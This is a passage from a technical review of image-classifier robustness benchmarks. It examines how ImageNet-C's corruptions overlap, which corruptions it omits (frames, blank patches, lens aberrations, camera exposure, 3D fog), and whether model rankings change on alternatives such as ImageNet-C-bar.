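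Laugros and colleagues write that this difference is "a direct consequence of the unbalance of ImageNet-C". They argue that the designers of AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment used ImageNet-C as a reference. If noise and blur count most toward the benchmark score, researchers who try to improve their score will end up with methods that handle noise and blur well.

This is plausible, but the table isn't enough to establish it, because other explanations would produce the same pattern. One is that the eight noise, blur and pixelation corruptions left more error to remove. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures, ResNet-50's error rate averages about 67% on those eight and about 54% on the other seven. The network also gets 23.9% of clean images wrong, so corruption causes only part of that error. Converted to the corruption-error scale, that part is 51.6 points for the eight and 39.5 points for the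 seven. A method that removed the same share of the added error everywhere would therefore improve about 1.3 times as much on the eight.

The actual ratios are higher, so the larger amount of error explains only part of the gap. SIN+IN removed about 19% of the removable error on the eight and 13% on the seven. The corresponding shares were 29% and 20% for AugMix, 43% and 25% for DeepAugment, and 41% and 13% for ANT. These shares are approximate because the published scores are whole numbers and the calculation assumes the clean error stays the same.

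Another possibility is that noise and blur are easier to repair by training, whatever benchmark researchers use. ANT has by far the most lopsided result, but it trains on noise, which should help with noise on any benchmark. Ordinary noise training is even more lopsided. In Yin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, it raised accuracy by an average of 13.1 points on the seven noise, blur and pixelation corruptions they included, and lowered it by 2.8 points on the other five.

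Two methods that did not aim at ImageNet-C give conflicting hints. Laugros and colleagues do not count Stylized-ImageNet among the methods that took ImageNet-C as their reference, yet its gains are about as uneven as AugMix's. AutoAugment was optimized only for accuracy on ordinary images. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it added 9.3 points on their seven noise, blur and pixelation corruptions and 5.9 on the other five. As shares of the accuracy lost to those corruptions, however, the gains were roughly even, at about 30% and 34%, which suggests that uneven gains aren't inevitable.

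We can't tell how much ImageNet-C has steered research from so few methods with so many differences between them. To find out, researchers would have to develop methods against benchmarks with different mixes of corruptions, and someone would have to compare the resulting methods. The group averages also don't support Laugros and colleagues' more specific comparison between blurs and brightness, since each average includes several other corruptions.

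### Why noise, some blurs and compression go together

The best available explanation concerns the scale of the detail that a corruption damages. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, much as a chord is a sum of notes. Slow waves, called low frequencies, make up broad areas of light and shade, while rapid waves, called high frequencies, make up edges, grain and fine texture.

Yin and colleagues subtracted the original images from their corrupted copies and calculated which frequencies made up the difference. If $X$ is an image, $C(X)$ its corrupted copy and $H$ a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies, then the high-frequency share of the corruption is

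$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^{2}}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^{2}}$$

Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail long before it obscures broad shapes. Many blurs also mainly remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies.

Networks use fine detail far more than people do. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only high frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the networks still labelled about half of them correctly. A network that depends on such detail will do badly when noise covers it or blur removes it. Training on noise should make the network depend less on fine detail, and so help with every corruption that damages it.

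To check, Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern at a time to the test images and measured each network's error rate. An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, had the same effect. When the researchers added random noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

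The same pattern appears in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The last column of this table is for a network trained and tested on images with high frequencies filtered out.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
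| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

The network trained on noise gained 24 points on glass blur, 17 on pixelation and 11 on JPEG, although it had not been trained on any of them. It also lost 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Adversarial training had similar benefits and lowered the score on fog by 17 points. It lowered the score on contrast by only 5 points, less than on clean images, so that loss may reflect a generally weaker network.

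The filter is useful evidence because it involves no noise. It improved accuracy on noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, and reduced it on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. The large gain on glass blur isn't surprising, since removing fine detail is itself a kind of blurring. The smaller gains on shot and impulse noise are better evidence of a shared cause.

The results also show that noise overlaps with some types of blur more than others, so "blur" is too broad a label for predicting what noise training will improve. Noise training greatly improved the network's performance on glass blur but worsened it on motion blur. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 10 points on glass blur and 3 on defocus blur, but did not raise it on zoom blur.

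Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because two corruptions can affect the same frequencies without overlapping. Yin and colleagues tried to improve accuracy on fog by training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog itself fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest.

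Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images have most of their content in the low frequencies. If so, training on low-frequency corruptions can't work by teaching the network to ignore the corrupted frequencies. This would explain why the noises and some blurs form a group while fog has no matching group, but it remains a hypothesis.

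A network can improve on noise without getting worse on fog. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C after removing its brightness and contrast operations, and it still raised accuracy from 67.7% to 78.3% on shot noise, from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast. It did worse than ordinary training only on pixelation. The trade-off between noise and fog seems to come from training on one narrow type of corruption.

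Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independant Attributes ?*, concluded that robustness to adversarial perturbations is independent of robustness to common ones. Yin and colleagues found clear links between the two, but with opposite signs for noise and fog. These findings may be compatible, because opposite links could cancel out over a sufficiently mixed set of corruptions and look like independence.

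### Overlap inside the networks

Another way to find related corruptions is to examine how training on them changes a network's weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. In *Robust Weight Signatures*, Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023) started several copies of a network from the same pretrained weights. They trained one copy on clean images and each of the others on images with a different corruption at the highest severity.

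Every copy has to learn the ordinary classification task, so much of the change in its weights has nothing to do with corruption. Cai and colleagues removed that part. Let $v_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the change in weights from clean training and $v_c$ the change from training on corruption $c$. The weight signature of $c$ is what remains of $v_c$ after subtracting its projection onto $v_{\mathrm{base}}$:

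$$\mathrm{RWS}_c = v_c - P_{v_{\mathrm{base}}}(v_c)$$

Two corruptions that require similar changes should have signatures that point in similar directions. Cai and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on a reduced version of ImageNet, the similarities reflected the benchmark's families of noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They also tested this directly by training a network on each corruption and measuring its accuracy on the others, and found much the same groups. Training on a corruption from one group sometimes reduced accuracy on another group.

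The signatures seem to contain the robustness itself. When Cai and colleagues added the matching signature to the first five layers of a clean-trained VGG-16, its average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 23.6% to 44.7%. Most of the signatures' strength and the clearest differences between corruptions were in the first layers, which respond to simple local features such as edges and textures. This fits the view that robustness to corruptions depends largely on how a network handles fine detail.

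This evidence is consistent with the overlapping scores for the noises, but not entirely with those for the wider group. If the signatures for noise and blur form separate clusters, a network may learn to cope with the two through partly different changes to its weights, even where training on one helps with the other. Both results can be true because similar accuracy doesn't require similar weights.

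Signatures also vary with the data. The signatures of the same corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are equally small, had similarities above 0.5, and some reached 0.8. Between CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet, some similarities were only a little above 0.3. For comparison, signatures of different corruptions mostly had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Gaussian noise also went from one of the more typical corruptions to one of the less typical when the researchers switched datasets. A table of overlaps from one dataset is therefore only a rough guide to the overlaps in another.

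### Limits of the overlapping score

Because the score divides by clean accuracy, a network can appear more robust simply by getting worse at clean images. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast from 82.3% to 77.0%, but it lowered clean accuracy even more, from 96.3% to 87.3%. The ratio that Laugros and colleagues use would rise from 0.85 to 0.88, which would count as an improvement. That is right if the purpose is to measure how much accuracy a network loses when the contrast changes, but someone who has to classify low-contrast pictures would still prefer the ordinarily trained network.

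The fractions become unreliable when a corruption does little harm, because training on it then brings little benefit and the denominator is close to zero. Suppose a clean-trained network keeps 0.92 of its accuracy under a brightness change, and training on brightness raises this to 0.94. If a noise-trained network reaches 0.93, the ratio is 0.5, but if it reaches 0.91, the ratio is −0.5. If the ratio in the other direction is 0.1, the score is 0.3 in the first case and zero in the second. The gap between 0.91 and 0.93 is small enough to arise by chance between two trainings of the same network.

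Repeated trainings would show how large these chance differences are. With fifteen corruptions and two architectures, the thirty trainings cover each combination only once, so the scores have no error bars. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 agree closely, which suggests that chance doesn't dominate the overall pattern, but this is weaker evidence about any particular small value. Laugros and colleagues give the score's range as 0 to 1, but the formula has no upper limit. A ratio can exceed 1 if training on a related corruption works better than training on the corruption being tested.

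The cut-off at zero removes information that a benchmark designer needs. Two corruptions score zero both when training on either has no effect on the other and when training on each makes the other much worse. In the second case, they are strongly but negatively related. If a method gains ten points on noise and loses ten on fog, an equal average of the two doesn't change, and a score of zero doesn't show that this might happen. Publishing the two fractions separately, with their signs, would solve the problem and would also show when training on one corruption helps with the other but not the reverse.

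The networks in these experiments trained on one corruption at a time, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Models in practical use train on more data and in more varied ways, so their robustness to one corruption might be related differently to their robustness to another. A later test of 21 ImageNet models gives the overlap score some support. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped corruptions by their overlap scores and found that robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same group and 0.10 when they were in different groups.

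## Which corruptions does ImageNet-C leave out?

A corruption missing from ImageNet-C matters most when gains on the benchmark don't carry over to it. Researchers have found that this clearly happens with images that have a plain frame or a blank patch, and probably happens with photographs taken with poor camera settings. ImageNet-C also tests only part of the range of strengths for the corruptions it includes.

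### The coverage test

Laugros and colleagues test whether a benchmark covers a corruption by using the overlapping score, which estimates how much training on each of two corruptions helps with the other. They compute the score between the candidate corruption and every corruption in the benchmark. If all the scores are zero, they conclude that the benchmark does not cover the candidate, because robustness on the benchmark should not imply robustness to the candidate.

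They tried a group of candidates that included image shear, artificial rain and coarser pixel values. Two of them did not overlap with any of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C:

- Border paints a frame of a single random shade around the edge of the image, 10 to 45 pixels thick.
- Obstruction paints a square of a single random shade at a random position, 50 to 120 pixels wide.

The images used were 224 by 224 pixels. The frame covers 17% to 64% of the image, and the square covers 5% to 29%.

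Fifteen zeros don't prove that ImageNet-C fails to cover a corruption, since a zero can come from a gain in one direction and a loss in the other. Laugros and colleagues also don't say how many candidates they tried, and a chance result becomes more likely with more candidates. Their check on finished networks is therefore important. The table shows corruption errors (CEs) for an ordinary ResNet-50 and four versions trained for robustness. The ImageNet-C column combines the two group averages from the previous section.

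| ResNet-50 version | Mean CE on ImageNet-C | CE on border | CE on obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 61 | 60 | 72 |

All four robust versions beat the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, but three of them do worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions, border and obstruction. DeepAugment scores best on ImageNet-C but worst on the new corruptions. With only one network per method, the smallest differences could be due to chance, but DeepAugment's losses of 7 and 9 points are less likely to be.

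AugMix is the exception, doing slightly better than the ordinary network on border and equally well on obstruction. This shows that the losses are avoidable, but not that ImageNet-C covers these corruptions, because the other three networks improved on the benchmark without improving on either. AugMix trains on shifted and rotated copies of images, which can have blank strips along their edges. This may have prepared the network for borders, though Laugros and colleagues did not test that explanation.

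### Blur from real lenses

A corruption can be missing from ImageNet-C's list and still be partly covered, as lens blur seems to be. ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads each point of light into an even disk, identical in every colour. Real lenses also produce lopsided or star-like smears that differ between colours, especially when the lens is cheaply made or heat has distorted it.

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built a benchmark of such effects called OpticsBench. They start from the distortion that a flawed lens causes in a wave of light, and write it as a sum of standard shapes known as Zernike polynomials:

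$$W_\lambda = \lambda \sum_{n,m} A_n^m\, Z_n^m$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, each $Z_n^m$ is one basic shape, and $A_n^m$ sets how much of that shape the lens adds. A Fourier transform gives the smear that a single point of light leaves in the picture. The researchers apply this smear to the whole image, with a separate version for each colour channel.

OpticsBench has four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and a mixture of defocus and spherical aberration. Müller and colleagues matched the size of each blur to ImageNet-C's defocus blur at the same severity, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the blur's shape and colour. They tested 70 networks on a million blurred images.

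The networks often ranked differently on lens blur than on defocus blur. Müller and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.276. Ignoring ties, a random pair of networks ranked in the same order on both blurs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Their smaller experiment, with five networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, suggests much closer agreement. In the published accuracies at the middle severity, switching from defocus blur to any of the four lens corruptions reverses the order of only one of the ten pairs of networks, which gives a tau of 0.8. Five networks are too few to overturn a result from 70, but they suggest that the low average may be partly due to many networks having nearly equal accuracy.

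Robustness also seems to transfer between the two kinds of blur. At the highest severity of astigmatism, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy, while a version trained with DeepAugment lost 52. When Müller and colleagues trained a DenseNet-161 on lens blur, its accuracy at the middle severity rose by 28 to 30 points on the four lens corruptions and by 18 points on defocus blur, which it had not been trained on. They take the smaller gain as evidence that the shape of the blur matters, but it is also evidence that the two kinds overlap considerably. They did not train on defocus blur and test on lens blur, which would be a more direct test of how well ImageNet-C's defocus blur covers lens blur.

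Müller and colleagues note that their stronger corruptions blur whole images more than lenses usually do. Blur this heavy is more realistic for small, distant objects, such as a pedestrian who takes up only a few dozen pixels.

### Camera settings and lighting

ImageNet-C alters photos that have already been taken, so it leaves out damage that happens during capture. When too much or too little light reaches the camera's sensor, the photo loses detail that software can't fully recover.

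Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) created this damage physically in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off, varying the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), the shutter speed and the size of the lens opening. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Its test half uses 27 manual combinations of settings and five automatic exposures in each lighting condition.

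Camera settings greatly affect accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original images, 80.1% of the photographs taken with the best manual settings, and only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. It averaged 50.2% across all the manual settings. But some photographs had lost the features that identify the object, so not all of these errors show a lack of robustness.

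Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways to see whether training for ImageNet-C helps. Every version also used cropping, resizing and flipping, and all accuracies below are for the same 200 classes.

| Added to the fine-tuning | Original images (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
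| Colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The loss is small enough to be chance, but the sizeable gain on ImageNet-C still brought no gain on the photographs. Transfer was also weak in the other direction. Training on the photographs added 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C. Part of the 6.2 points may come from familiarity with the screen and camera, since the training and test photographs came from the same studio.

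Another comparison by Baek and colleagues suggests the opposite. A ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% over the manual settings, 11.2 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. They list this network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than the augmentations. The fine-tuning experiment separates the two causes better, but it tests only a short period of training on a small set of images.

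Photographs of a screen also test lighting imperfectly, because a screen produces its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* with ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs taken under six lighting conditions. These photographs show printed pictures, which reflect the room's light as most real objects do (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025).

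### Effects that depend on distance

In a real fog, a distant tree fades more than a nearby one. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, and its motion blur smears the foreground and background equally. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed twenty corruptions, most of which take the geometry of the scene into account. They include fog, camera motion, shadows, selective focus, and objects partly hidden behind others. For fog, they use a standard optical model:

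$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\bigl(1-t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

The foggy pixel $I(x)$ is a mixture of the clean pixel $R(x)$ and the fog colour $A$. The share of light that gets through, $t(x)$, shrinks as the distance $d(x)$ grows. The thickness of the fog is set by $\beta$. If half the light from an object gets through at 20 metres, a quarter gets through at 40 metres and an eighth at 60.

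ImageNet photographs have no distance measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated distances with a separate network. To check the estimates, they used scenes with known distances and corrupted the images once with the estimated distances and once with the true ones. A test model's errors on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.79.

For ImageNet classifiers, the new corruptions gave broadly similar results to ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT had a lower mean corruption error than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on the 3D version. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version. Some of the benefit of robust training is therefore specific to ImageNet-C, though much less than with border and obstruction.

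Most of Kar and colleagues' experiments concern other tasks, such as estimating which way each surface in a picture faces. One of these experiments suggests that training on 3D corruptions helps with ImageNet-C's corruptions more than the reverse. Training a network on ImageNet-C's corruptions reduced its error on those corruptions from 6.43 to 5.78, but its error on the 3D ones only from 6.13 to 5.94. When the researchers added 3D effects to the training, both errors fell by about half a point, to 5.32 and 5.42. If classifiers behave similarly, the 3D corruptions would be more useful for training.

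Kar and colleagues also argue that their corruptions overlap little with ImageNet-C's, because the errors the two sets cause in a single network have an average correlation of only 0.30. But the average among ImageNet-C's own corruptions is 0.32, so this measure hardly separates the two sets. It also compares errors across images, whereas coverage depends on whether a network robust to one corruption is robust to another.

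### Geometric and colour changes

ImageNet-C includes elastic transformation but no plain rotation, shift or change of size. These changes are common in practice because people tilt their cameras and stand at different distances. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports that a rotation of 10 degrees or a zoom of 20% can lower ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy by more than 1%. Many ImageNet-C corruptions lower accuracy far more, by tens of points.

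Geometric changes do more damage when someone chooses them to cause an error. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) describes a search for the smallest geometric change that alters a network's prediction. Very small changes, some imperceptible, were enough to alter the predictions of ImageNet networks. This worst-case result is weak evidence of the average accuracy that a corruption benchmark measures.

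ImageNet-C includes few colour changes. Its fifteen test corruptions include brightness and contrast, but saturation is only among the four extras, and none of them shifts the hue. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on random colour changes and on a combined shift of hue, saturation and brightness. The different types of noise had similar effects on people's accuracy to one another, and so did most types of blur, but each of the two colour changes had its own pattern. This is a reason to test colour separately, although the pattern may be different for networks.

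### Missing strengths

Even when ImageNet-C includes a corruption, it tests that corruption only partly if the five severities are too similar. Each severity is a setting of an algorithm, and the same setting can affect images differently. For example, adding the same amount of brightness can wash out a pale photograph and make a dark one easier to see.

Shen and colleagues therefore measured strength by its effect on the image. They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered copy. The visual change between an image $x$ and its corrupted copy $x'$ is

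$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \max\bigl(0,\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\bigr)$$

The measure of information loss runs from 0 (none lost) to 1 (all lost). Shen and colleagues divided this range into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 test images. For comparison, they built their own test sets by drawing each corruption's strength at random from a continuous range.

| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by random strengths |
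|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 39% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C covers between a third and three fifths of the range of visual change, even though it has five times as many images per corruption as the new sets. It has almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5, so it hardly tests mild Gaussian noise.

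To score a network, Shen and colleagues plot its accuracy against the visual change, fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ and take the area under it:

$$\hat{R}_a = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

This score ranks some networks differently. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, a network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet is more accurate than one also trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but over the full range it is less accurate. Mild noise probably explains the reversal, since a network never trained on ordinary photographs is likely to do poorly on nearly clean images.

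The same study compared the networks with people. The 7,718 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. If $s^h$ is the human curve and $s^m$ the network's, the human-relative score is

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max\bigl(0,\ s^h(v)-s^m(v)\bigr)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s^h(v)\,dv}$$

A network scores 1 if it matches or beats people at every level of visual change. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57 on glass blur and 0.52 on frost. None of the 21 networks scored 1 for accuracy on Gaussian noise. The best three beat people only when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where human accuracy was falling quickly.

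Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images corrupted at continuously varying strengths, which raised its score to 0.77 on glass blur and 0.69 on frost. They did not compare this with fine-tuning at ImageNet-C's five severities, so the gain may come more from training on the corruptions than from the wider range of strengths.

A benchmark with a continuous range of corruption still depends on its designer's judgement. Shen and colleagues weight every level of visual change equally, as ImageNet-C does with its severities, but they suggest other weightings for particular uses, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic. Near the top of the range, people can no longer recognise the object, and the original label may no longer apply. VIF works only for changes to pixel values, so the method can't yet handle rotation and other geometric changes.

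### When does an omission matter?

Each of these studies adds some corruptions but leaves out others. Kar and colleagues write that their set is not exhaustive. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists more sets that supplement ImageNet-C, including ImageNet-C-bar, whose ten corruptions look different from the originals, and Continuously Changing Corruptions, which applies corruptions in pairs.

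No benchmark can include every corruption, so leaving one out does not by itself make a benchmark faulty. A missing corruption matters if it occurs where people will use the model, or if it reveals a weakness that the existing corruptions don't.

The border and obstruction corruptions reveal a weakness that ImageNet-C does not measure. Three methods that improve a network's performance on ImageNet-C worsen its performance on these two corruptions. The cause is unknown, but the methods may make a network rely less on fine detail and more on overall shape, which a frame or a large square can interrupt.

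Plain frames are common in scanned photographs, screenshots and film stills, but rare in car camera images. Objects often hide other objects in almost every setting, but the objects in front are seldom flat squares of one shade. Kar and colleagues call random masking with such squares unnatural because it ignores the content of the picture. In their own version, a real object blocks the view of another, for example a plant in front of a fridge.

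Border therefore belongs in a benchmark for systems that process scans or screenshots. The case for including obstruction is weaker because it rests on the assumption that a network's accuracy on images partly covered by a blank square predicts its accuracy when real objects are in the way. Researchers could check this by testing the same five networks on photographs of partly hidden objects.

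## Do model rankings change when the set of corruptions changes?

Changing the set of corruptions can reverse the ranking of two models only if each is better than the other on some corruptions. Among ordinary networks, one model is often better than another on every corruption, but this is less common among the training methods that compete on ImageNet-C.

### When the order can't change

Suppose a benchmark gives each corruption $c$ a weight $w_c$ of zero or more. The difference between the scores of models A and B is then

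$$S^{A}-S^{B}=\sum_{c} w_c\left(\mathrm{CE}^{A}_{c}-\mathrm{CE}^{B}_{c}\right)$$

If A has the lower corruption error (CE) on every corruption, no term in the sum can be positive, so A has the better score whatever the weights. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's table of results, ResNet-50 has a lower CE than the smaller ResNet-18 on all fifteen corruptions, by 2 points on glass blur and up to 12 on fog and brightness. Dropping the blurs, averaging by family or replacing AlexNet with another baseline would leave ResNet-50 ahead, because each change affects only the weights.

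The seven networks in that table make 21 pairs, and in 16 of them one network is at least as good as the other on every corruption, going by the rounded scores. Even some of the other five rankings would be hard to reverse by reweighting the corruptions. VGG-19, an older network, makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on clean images but beats it on only two corruptions, fog (75 against 78) and brightness (68 against 69). A designer would have to give those two a combined weight of about 73% to put VGG-19 ahead, compared with 13% in the plain average.

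The argument covers only the 15 corruptions on the list, so ResNet-18 could still beat ResNet-50 on a different one.

### Measuring how similar two transformations are

Mintun and colleagues suspected that robustness training methods do well on ImageNet-C partly because their training images resemble its corruptions, even though they don't include those corruptions. To test this, they needed a way to measure the resemblance.

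They used a classifier with only routine training. Just before it chooses a label, such a network represents the image as a list of numbers, its features. Write $\hat{f}(x)$ for the features of image $x$. Mintun and colleagues describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in the features over a sample of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat{f}(t(x))-\hat{f}(x)\right]$$

Two transformations are similar if the average changes they make to an image's features are close in Euclidean distance. Because the measure compares features rather than pixels, two algorithms can count as similar even when they work differently.

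A training method usually applies many random transformations, so a whole collection has to be compared with one corruption. The distance between their averages predicts error badly, as Mintun and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error hardly changed until the share was almost zero. They argue that a few noisy images are enough because networks can memorise rare examples.

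They therefore measure the distance from the corruption to the closest transformation in the collection, and call this the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

$p_a$ is the random process that generates the training transformations, $\mathbb{A}$ is a finite sample from it, and $p_c$ is the corruption, which is also partly random. If a method's sampled transformations were at distances of 4, 3 and 0.5 from fog, its minimal sample distance to fog would be 0.5. In the experiments on small CIFAR-10 images, the sample had 100,000 transformations.

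### Does similarity predict error?

Mintun and colleagues formed all 512 subsets of the nine image operations that AugMix uses, five geometric and four affecting colour. They trained a network with each subset and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the subset's minimal sample distance to that corruption.

For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a Spearman rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues think the correlation may be weak for brightness because brightness is a single simple property that varies a lot between images, and their features may represent it poorly. Features from a different network, VGG-19, gave much the same pattern.

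A correlation of this kind could have a simpler cause. A subset with more operations has more chances to come close to any corruption, and more varied training may work better regardless of similarity. Another of their experiments partly addresses this objection. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small fixed selections. Training on about 1,000 random transformations worked as well as using all of AugMix. Around 100 of the closest ones worked slightly better, by about one percentage point, while the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. All of these transformations came from the same method, so similarity itself seems to matter.

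This makes it harder to keep training and test separate. Patch Gaussian is close to the noise corruptions, as expected of a method that adds noise. It is also close to glass blur, probably because that corruption shuffles nearby pixels at random, so removing Gaussian noise from the test would not remove its advantage.

### Building a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains part of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that are unlike it. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to find out. The procedure had four steps:

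1. They adapted thirty new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, each at ten severities that left the picture recognisable to people.
2. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five severities. An ordinary network's average error on a candidate had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. They measured how far each candidate was from ImageNet-C.
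4. They ranked the thirty corruptions by their average contribution to that distance, repeated the whole procedure five times, and kept the top ten.

The distance in the third step is

$$d(\mathbb{C}_{\mathrm{new}},\mathbb{C}_{\mathrm{IN\text{-}C}})=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathbb{C}_{\mathrm{new}}}\left[\min_{c'\sim\mathbb{C}_{\mathrm{IN\text{-}C}}} d_{\mathrm{MMD}}(c,c')\right]$$

where $d_{\mathrm{MMD}}$ is the distance between the average feature changes of two corruptions. The minimum ensures that a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from everything in ImageNet-C.

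Matching the difficulty was necessary because heavily distorted images are likely to lie farther away. Without the limit on error, the procedure would probably have picked the hardest corruptions at their highest severities. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before they looked at results for any robust training method, so the failures of particular methods didn't influence which corruptions they chose.

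The ten corruptions are blue noise, plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, waves of a single frequency, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and caustic refraction, which resembles a view through rippling water.

### Rankings on the two benchmarks

The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 networks on both benchmarks, as percentages not divided by AlexNet's errors. The corrupted images were not compressed. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs. ANT and the two DeepAugment entries are single published networks with somewhat different training settings. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of each network's improvement over the ordinary network on ImageNet-C remains on ImageNet-C-bar.

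| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 ± 0.4 | 57.7 ± 0.2 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 0.3 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 ± 0.1 | 55.8 ± 0.3 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 ± 0.2 | 56.6 ± 0.4 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 ± 0.7 | 52.4 ± 0.2 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
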